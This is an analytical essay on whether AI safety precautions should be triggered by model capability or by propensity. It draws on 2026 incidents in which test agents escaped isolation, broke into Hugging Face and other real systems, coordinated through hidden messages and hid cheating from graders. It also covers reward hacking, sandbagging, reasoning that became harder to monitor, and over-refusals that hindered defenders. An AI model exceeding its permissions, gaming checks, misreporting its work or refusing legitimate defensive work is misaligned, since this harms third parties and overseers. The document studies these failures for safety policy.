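Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, because a model may behave well only when it thinks it is being checked. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it was concerned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment, and it noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

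Later models have made the problem worse. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor. The two models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. The scores alone do not show whether the newer model is equally well behaved, or behaves slightly worse but is better at noticing the test.

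Investigators who have closely studied the same models can still disagree about why they behave as they do. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. A developer deciding whether to relax a precaution would need to know which, since only improvement from training would be likely to last into real use.

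Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests, models explained away evidence that their targets were real and attacked systems they might otherwise have left alone. So testers cannot assume that a simulation overstates the danger when a model behaves badly, or understates it when the model behaves well.

### Reading the reasoning

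Testers can get around a misleading test by reading what a model writes while it works. If it writes that it is being tested, or that it plans to cheat, they learn something they could not have learned from its final answer. This works only while the model's writing reflects what it is doing, and developers can accidentally make that writing less accurate.

Google described such an accident when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, both in a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and in the longer safety report. In a small training run that did not feed into any product, a penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly, had reached the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted by Cheng, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning over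 the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silent and 89 open, there would be 126 by the end, 46 silent and 80 open. A monitor that counted open shortcuts would have shown a small improvement, and one that counted suspicious words a large one, even though the model was cheating more. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the other run.

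For this reason, Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But the evidence can weaken even without such a mistake. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and Lindsey expects models to do more of their thinking without writing it down as they become more capable.

### Whether alignment training carries over

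Testers could sample fewer situations if good behaviour in training reliably spread to new ones, but the findings on this are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the training had been about other people's choices. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results in separate audits.

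In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training made its models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. She also writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

Some fixes work beyond the tests used to develop them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits made up of long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the researchers chose problems that already had good public benchmarks, and developers most want reassurance about problems that nobody can measure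 yet.

Writing about Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, Lindsey was more pessimistic, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the better results, because each of those came from a particular kind of training and particular tests. Considering both, a developer has reason to expect some improvement outside the tests but can't say how much.

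### A safety argument that rests on weakness

In its August report, Anthropic tries to draw a conclusion from evidence of this quality. It considers eight ways a misaligned model could raise the risk of catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code for later models to exploit, or copying itself outside the company. It then separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it might have missed, and misalignment that appears everywhere from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

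Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. Earlier models with similar training had not shown it, and when researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave, the misbehavior was not subtle. The company became less sure of the second reason after the Hugging Face incident. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it relies partly on its models' current limits, since a catastrophic plan would require many difficult steps to go right. It also expects that a model would make several harmful attempts before one succeeded, and that its monitoring would catch at least one.

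Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. From examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they had the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it redacted nothing.

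The argument that risk is low because capability is limited gets weaker with each more capable model. In the two-observer example, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 below the threshold and 0.1 above it. Below the threshold, a developer could keep the risk from misalignment at 0.1% even if its model were certain to try. Above it, the developer would have to show that the chance of an attempt was at most 1%. Meeting that standard required about 300 million clean runs for a model with a million uses. A safeguard that stopped 80% of attempts would raise the limit to 5%, but that would still be hard to prove for a model that may recognise its tests.

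Capability evidence can therefore support a safety argument on its own only while a model is weak. Once the model is strong, the developer has to rely on safeguards and propensity, and METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's evidence on both was insufficient for that.

### What can change after the test

Even an accurate measurement can go out of date. Capability usually rises as users find better prompts and build better tools. A developer can allow for this with a margin. In the two-observer example, the safeguard became worthwhile when the chance of success reached 3.4%. If the developer thinks later improvements could triple the model's success rate, it should apply the safeguard when its own tests show about 1.1%. The margin is a guess, but the developer can inform it with records of how much earlier models improved after release.

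Propensity can change faster and in any direction. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, each attempt to fix a problem in a small model took about 30 minutes of training on a single advanced chip. Those attempts improved the models' behaviour, but someone who stole a model's weights could also retrain it to behave worse. Google's run shows that a developer can change a model's habits unintentionally. If training has shaped a model's character only in narrow contexts, a new job could bring out different behaviour without any retraining. No margin covers these changes in behaviour, because a low rate of misbehaviour in one setting puts no limit on the rate in another.

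A developer that controls a model's weights can at least test again whenever it retrains the model or gives it a new use. It cannot retest a copy that someone else has retrained, but its earlier capability findings remain a usable minimum for what that copy can do.

### How far the premise holds

Capability and propensity tests can both show that a model is dangerous more reliably than they can show that it is safe. A working exploit proves that a model can write one, and a documented break-in proves that it will sometimes exceed its instructions. But a model with a low hacking score or no record of bad behaviour might still be dangerous if it had more attempts, better tools or no sign that it was being watched.

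A capability trigger has the advantage of needing only high scores, the reliable half of the capability evidence, to turn precautions on. A high hacking score is hard to fake and does not depend on the model's goals. Turning precautions off because a model behaves well would rely on the unreliable half of the propensity evidence, and the good behaviour would have to persist after the model was stolen, retrained or given a different job. To that extent, the premise that capability is easier to measure than propensity is right, at least for skills that a program can check. The premise is much weaker for AI research, where METR and Anthropic could examine many of the same data and disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

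The premise gives less support to leaving precautions off when a model scores below the threshold. This is a small problem for a weak model, which probably could not sandbag convincingly. But a low score from a model like GPT-6 Astra, which could underperform undetected when pushed to, would reassure only someone who already had good reason to believe the model was trying.

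## What happened when thresholds were crossed in 2026

Anthropic set a precedent in May 2025 when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a weapons-related capability. It added classifiers to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal. Both measures addressed misuse, not unauthorised actions by the model.

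In August 2026 OpenAI made a similar finding about hacking and took precautions against both malicious users and the model itself. By then, its models had broken into another company's systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, with the safeguards it uses in its products switched off. The tests had no internet connection apart from a service that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

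*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. The investigation, for METR, took place over six days at OpenAI's premises. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models ran as many separate agents, which had found a way to leave one another messages and used it to share discoveries and divide up the work.

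OpenAI found several causes. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around their tasks, and training sometimes rewarded this. The benchmark's 898 tasks also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Most agents already had the answer they needed but believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so attacking Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

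Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and took no further part. One paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. According to the OpenAI technical report, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity then disabled the package service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later, before the managers responsible for security understood that the agents were communicating. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July.

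OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring protects against misuse, misalignment and accident, so OpenAI could have justified it without predicting what the model would try. But it had based the decision on its estimate of the model's capabilities.

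### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, a model still in development. The company gives that rating to models that can attack hardened systems without a person directing each step. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of its development over safety.

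The pause is weaker evidence for capability triggers than it seems, because OpenAI was responding to two events at once. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But it later said, in its 1 September announcement, that it had paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to give engineers time to harden the training systems. The finding about Astra led more directly to OpenAI monitoring all of Astra's work with tools and applying the strictest security rules to that work. According to OpenAI, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to meet those rules on 18 August.

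The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between tasks. Small detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

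OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark in which models write attacks that exploit known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed Sol on this test while producing much less text, and it also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

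OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers would initially have access to the model's most advanced hacking features.

### Safeguards for users and for the model

OpenAI said its safeguards for Astra had to cover both malicious users directing the model to attack critical systems and the model taking unauthorised actions when nobody wanted harm.

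For misuse, OpenAI tested whether the models would refuse forbidden requests for hacking help when a user tried to jailbreak them. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for Sol. At those rates, an attacker who made five independent attempts would still succeed at least once 36% of the time against Astra and 93% of the time against Sol. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, investigates suspicious accounts, and has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers risky.

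OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions with a honeypot based on the Hugging Face incident. A honeypot offers a model a tempting target to see whether the model will take it. Each model received the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, with instructions to write attacks and without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. The model could work on its task or try to compromise the security systems around it. Sol tried to compromise them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did and still solved some tasks legitimately.

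Neither figure is an estimate of what would happen in ordinary use. OpenAI found separately that a model's tendency to compromise its surroundings in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The 56% therefore describes Sol in a situation that makes this behaviour unusually likely. Before publishing Astra's result, OpenAI had concentrated its alignment work on the behaviours that led to the incident, which may partly explain Astra's clean record. A model that has learned not to misbehave in this situation may still do so in others.

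Other tests also favoured Astra, though less decisively. In simulated office work, it never tried to get round an automatic reviewer's decision to reject one of its actions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, it was still flagged for serious misbehaviour, but received about half as many flags as Sol, according to OpenAI. OpenAI added automatic monitoring for unauthorised actions to the public release, even though Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

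### What the threshold caught and what it missed

A single finding about hacking skill led to stronger refusals and restricted access, which suited Observer A, who worries mainly about criminals. It also led to monitoring and tests of whether the model stays within its permissions, which suited Observer B. Both observers could support the Critical rating without settling their disagreement.

The threshold's wording helped OpenAI cover the model's own conduct, because it requires safeguards during development as well as before release. But the Hugging Face incident less than four weeks earlier had also shown what an unauthorised attack looked like, and OpenAI might not have covered the model's conduct so thoroughly without that example.

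The rating came too late to prevent that incident. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The company had rated Sol only High and had not rated the research model Critical either, so the rules for Critical models applied to neither. A defender of capability triggers could reply that the rule was sound but the measurement was wrong. Sol and the research model had found unknown flaws and attacked another company's working systems without anyone directing them, which is close to OpenAI's description of a Critical model. Measurement was difficult partly because OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they shared discoveries across tests and achieved well beyond what any one of them might have managed alone. A test of a single agent can therefore underestimate what a group can do.

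The comparison between Astra and Sol is harder to explain as a mistake in measurement. Astra was the better hacker but was much less inclined to attack systems outside its task. If its record of no such attempts came from 100 tests, OpenAI could be 95% confident that Astra's rate of attempts in those conditions was below about 3%. Astra would then pose the greater risk of an unauthorised break-in only if its attempts were more than about 19 times as likely to succeed as Sol's. Astra would still be the more useful model for a criminal who could get round the refusals.

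The ranking is limited because OpenAI compared Astra with Sol, which was not the main attacker at Hugging Face. Astra's good behaviour also does not extend to closely related models. Astra took no part in the incident, but on 19 July another internal model from the same family used material left behind by the earlier agents to gain wide access to OpenAI's own network. That model's later training had differed from Astra's, and later training shapes much of a model's behaviour.

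### Intrusions during other companies' tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into real organisations' systems. It disclosed a fourth in September. The same outside company had built all four tests. Each model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards against hacking that it uses in released models.

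Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records. An internal research model entered the accounts of organisations unconnected with its task. In a fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task. Anthropic did not discover this until August.

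Other developers had similar incidents. Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked an outside system (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). It attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by an independent testing company. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (The Indian Express).

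Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates its first three cases from the UK AI Security Institute's test, which deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. A misconfiguration therefore cannot explain the model's unauthorised actions in that test, which makes it harder to blame its earlier conduct entirely on the test setup.

### Misalignment, accident or operator error

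Mythos 5's attack on the repository fits at least three descriptions. It was an operator error, because people had connected the model to the internet by mistake. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, as its instructions stated. If it believed this, the harm was also an accident, because neither the model nor any person intended to damage real systems. But the attack was also misalignment, because the model had seen plenty of evidence that the systems were real and still took actions that its developer would reject.

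Security specialists tended to blame the setup. McKerchar had called the Hugging Face breach more of a containment story than an attacker story, and in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as explaining the incidents by both a "failure of operational security" and the fact that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

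In September, Anthropic published a more careful assessment of the models' conduct. Its researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents, changed the evidence in front of them, and observed whether they still attacked. These reruns help distinguish between the descriptions, since a model that attacks only because it has its facts wrong should stop once it has the right ones.

| Model | What it wrote about the target | What happened in reruns |
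|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It was part of a simulation | Clearer signs that the target was real made little difference; unambiguous evidence stopped the attack |
| Internal research model | The internet was a full replica, until it realised otherwise and stopped | It usually carried on attacking |
| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue |

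Opus 4.7's behavior comes closest to an honest mistake about the limits of its task, although it almost never checked whether it had permission to attack a company it knew was real. Mythos 5 responded so little to the evidence that a simple mistake is a poor explanation for its behavior. The research model looks the most reassuring in the original transcript, but the reruns suggest that it stopped partly by luck.

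Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two forms of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Some agents at OpenAI, however, had tried to alter their records to hide their cheating from the grader. Anthropic also believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned. Misalignment and operator error can both explain the incidents, since people could have prevented the harm by correcting either one.

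In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting how they would behave on the real internet.

### What a rule neutral about intent would have required

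A skilled hacking model needs a secure test environment whichever of these explanations is correct. For any model above a given level of hacking skill, a trigger that did not depend on intent could have required the developer to check the isolation itself before testing without the usual safeguards, monitor the model's actions in real time, and have staff ready to stop the run. These precautions would apply whether the developer expected the model to cheat, misunderstand its target, or encounter a faulty network setting.

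Monitoring and direct checks of isolation would have addressed different failures at the two companies. Anthropic's main problem was that the isolation it had specified was not actually in place, which a direct check could have revealed. OpenAI did have isolation, but its models broke through it, so monitoring would have mattered more there. Neither company's written rules clearly required these precautions. OpenAI tied its safeguards against misalignment to large-scale internal use, and Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking.

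The threshold for such a rule would have to be fairly low. Opus 4.6 was far worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws, yet an early version of Opus 4.6 still entered real systems. Many real networks are much easier to attack than a hardened browser. A trigger set at OpenAI's Critical level would therefore have missed Anthropic's January incident and the one at Hugging Face.

Some safeguards built against criminals would also have worked here, but Anthropic and OpenAI had switched them off to measure what the models could do. Anthropic tested its misuse classifiers for Claude Fable 5 on the three main incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. Its classifiers for dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. A classifier that recognises an attack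 can sometimes stop it regardless of who or what intended it, so these safeguards are more useful against misaligned or mistaken models than their purpose suggests.

How well monitoring works also depends on what the monitor examines. Anthropic's new system for blocking actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. A rule that required monitoring without testing it on cases like these could leave the same gap.

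Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. It adopted them after finding the intrusions, not because a model had crossed a published capability threshold.

### Anthropic meets its research threshold

Anthropic determined on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the company's stock-market filing. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The threshold allows this because it covers an expected doubling in the speed of AI progress as well as an observed one. A day earlier, the company had said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

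The two statements are compatible because one concerns a model and the other a trend. Benchmark results show acceleration only after the research that produced it is done. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in early November it added that this had happened before. A threshold based on expected progress can therefore trigger precautions earlier, but outsiders cannot check a forecast as easily as a test score.

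Anthropic had estimated in August that progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two, but the judgement was close. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private risk report. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a factor of 1.97 would bring a gain of about 76-fold, and a factor of two would bring 81-fold. That difference matters little for safety but could decide whether the threshold applied. METR had considered it plausible that the threshold was crossed by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it was not.

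METR had access to extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern for a company worried about acceleration, but the redactions leave the public unable to judge the forecast on which the threshold determination rests.

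The immediate consequences were smaller than at OpenAI. Anthropic told investors that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. It plans to log its development work, do more security research, and use AI to look for suspicious conduct by staff and models. Its conditional promises to delay development apply when it has a model that has crossed the threshold, so on a strict reading a determination based on future models would not trigger them.

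The company did slow down later that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, which bears directly on the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. Amodei presented these actions as voluntary first steps towards principles he wants legislators to adopt. Anthropic's (2026) policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version of the policy as current.

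## The objection that caution goes to the wrong models

OpenAI applied its strictest precautions of 2026 to Astra, although Astra had behaved far better than the less capable Sol in tests of unauthorised action. Critics of capability triggers would expect this from any rule that leaves out propensity. They object that such rules require too much precaution for a capable model when there is strong evidence that it behaves well, and too little for a less capable model when there is evidence that it behaves badly.

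### Who makes the objection

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) argue in *PropensityBench* that rules based on capability can neglect weaker models. They say that testing only what a model can do leaves a "critical blind spot", because a model that lacks a dangerous skill may already be inclined to use it and may gain it quickly through further training or better tools. They want developers to test propensity before deploying frontier models.

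To separate inclination from skill, the researchers gave models simulated tools that would do the dangerous work for them. Each of 5,874 tasks, in hacking, self-copying, biology and chemistry, offered a safe tool and a harmful one, both of which were supposed to be able to complete the job. The instructions told the model not to use the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool then returned errors, while messages put the model under increasing pressure, such as a tight deadline or a shortage of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% on a measure of how readily a model turns to the harmful tool, and OpenAI's o3 scored lowest. These scores were largely unrelated to general capability, so ranking the models by skill would have poorly predicted which ones misbehaved.

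These scores measure how 2025 models behaved under pressure, when the safe route had stopped working, so they are not estimates of ordinary behavior. They also cover only what a model chooses to do, so a model that never took an unsafe route in the test could still be useful to a criminal who stole it.

The complaint about capable, well-behaved models is mostly implied. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* quotes Apollo Research's example of a powerful model that could create new pandemics but is "aligned enough to never do it in practice". The example was meant to explain the difference between two kinds of test, but it also implies that a capability test alone would overstate the danger. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, testers need to assess a system's propensities to judge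 how likely its dangerous capabilities are to cause harm. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes capability as one of several possible risk indicators. Concluding that well-behaved models should face lighter rules would be a further step.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 questionnaire that put a version of that step to experts. One statement was that capability thresholds should rely more on propensities as systems become more capable, and another was that the people who set thresholds should become more willing to accept false positives, meaning overestimates of risk. These proposals conflict when a capable model behaves well, because relying on propensity would relax its precautions while accepting false positives would keep them.

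### What good behaviour changes

Observers A and B both valued the shared safeguard at 29.6 units for a model above the threshold. Suppose B, who worries mainly about the model itself, sees good test results and lowers the estimated chance of a misaligned attempt from 0.30 to 0.01. B's estimate of total risk falls from 3.7% to 0.8%, and the safeguard is then worth 6.4 units to B, less than its cost of 10.

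Observer A, who worries mainly about criminals, had put the chance of a misaligned attempt at only 0.02. If evidence that a model stays within its permissions cut that chance almost to zero, the safeguard would still be worth about 28 units to A. Such evidence is irrelevant to the risk from thieves or malicious users, so it changes the decision only for someone who thought misalignment was the main threat.

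Some good behaviour does reduce misuse. If A's estimate of 0.30 assumed refusals as weak as Sol's, A might lower it to about 0.12 for Astra, in proportion to the fall in an attacker's chance of success over five attempts, from 93% to 36%. The safeguard would still be worth about 15 units. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that resistance to hidden instructions in web pages and other outside material rose from 96.2% to 99.8% in internal tests, which cuts the share of successful hijackings about eighteenfold. But someone who stole and retrained the model could undo both improvements.

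The safeguard stops being worthwhile to B once the chance of a misaligned attempt falls below 0.055. That is about a 5.5-fold reduction, so B doesn't need evidence strong enough to reduce the chance thirtyfold. However, B also has to consider whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, or whether its good behaviour will fail in new settings.

If the evidence is sound, dropping the safeguard saves B 10 units and loses 6.4 units of protection, a net gain of 3.6. If the evidence is worthless and the true chance is still 0.30, dropping the safeguard leaves B 19.6 units worse off. B should therefore drop it only if the chance that the evidence is worthless is below about 16%.

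Current evidence makes it hard to be that confident. Sehwag and colleagues found that o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when they gave harmful tools harmless-sounding names, even though the tools did the same things and the model still received explicit warnings about the consequences. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, suggests that some behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign.

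The worry about misleading behaviour is therefore a good reply to the objection for a model like Astra, which could evade its monitors when testers told it to. The reply is weaker for a model that does one narrow job in conditions similar to those in its tests, because it encounters fewer new settings in which its behaviour could change.

The size of the possible harm matters too. If serious harm meant a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the safeguard would be worth 64 units to B even after the good evidence. The risk of misuse and accidents alone would justify it, even if the model behaved perfectly.

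The objection is most persuasive for safeguards that address only misalignment. Such a safeguard was worth 24 units to B before the good evidence and would be worth 0.8 afterwards. OpenAI says that monitoring the public release of Astra for unauthorised actions takes significant computing power. If Astra's alignment results hold in ordinary use, that monitoring is easier to call excessive than the protections against theft or criminal users.

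### What bad behaviour changes

Evidence of bad behaviour matters little to the risk of catastrophe if a model really is weak. Suppose new evidence about a model below the threshold raises B's estimated chance of a misaligned attempt from 0.30 to 0.90. Each attempt still has only a 0.001 chance of success, so the shared safeguard is worth just 0.8 units. The capability trigger correctly stays off in this case.

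But the capability test may be wrong. If there is a 15% chance that the model is above the threshold, the safeguard is worth 12.3 units to B with the bad evidence and 4.7 without it. The bad evidence also lowers the chance of test error at which B should adopt the safeguard, from 33% to 12%. When capability is uncertain, bad behaviour should therefore lead developers to act on a smaller chance that the model is above the threshold.

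Such evidence should also influence A. Evidence strong enough to raise B's estimate from 30% to 90% multiplies the odds of misalignment by 21, which would raise A's estimate from 2% to 30%. The table shows what the safeguard is worth to each observer in each case, always at a cost of 10 units.

| What the observers know | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, no evidence about behaviour | 29.6 | 29.6 |
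| Above the threshold, strong evidence of good behaviour | 28.0 | 6.4 |
| Certainly below the threshold, strong evidence of bad behaviour | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Low score with a 15% chance of error, no evidence about behaviour | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Low score with a 15% chance of error, strong evidence of bad behaviour | 8.2 | 12.3 |

A still would not adopt the safeguard at a 15% chance of error, but would at 18%. Unlike the good evidence, which drove A and B apart, the bad evidence brings A much closer to B's position. The table may also understate the effect. A model that deceives people elsewhere is more likely to have deliberately underperformed in its capability test, so the chance of error should be higher than 15%.

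A weak model can also do damage that takes no dangerous skill. Suppose a misbehaving agent would cause 20 units of ordinary loss, for instance by deleting files. A safeguard that removed 80% of this risk would be worth 14.4 units if the chance of misbehaviour were 0.90, and 4.8 if it were 0.30. The critics are right that a trigger for catastrophic capabilities would miss this risk, although a company would usually have other reasons to fix an agent that deletes customers' files.

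Developers sometimes test the behaviour of models that are not especially capable. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a model that scored about 24% on a virology test, compared with 22% for human experts and 41% for the strongest comparison model. The report also includes a propensity test for honesty, which checked whether the model contradicts what it knows, on the grounds that unsafe tendencies can emerge without being taught. Such a test reveals little about whether a model would break into a network, but it could help a developer decide how far to trust the model's other results.

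Sol behaves worse than Astra, and OpenAI's interim monitoring rule covers both, but it covers Sol only because of Sol's capability. The rule would not cover a less capable model that behaved even worse.

### What unnecessary caution costs

Hugging Face's staff first investigated the July break-in using leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. With it they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's models, running with their product safeguards off, so the safeguards hindered only the defenders. Hugging Face nonetheless says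 its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 real requests from a US student cyber-defence competition. Models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Refusals were most common on the tasks that mattered most to keeping systems running safely.

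Such refusals can increase the danger they are meant to reduce. For A, a misuse-only safeguard was worth 24 units and cost 10, a net benefit of 14. If it also hindered defenders enough to add 14 units of losses from attackers using other models, it would have no net benefit.

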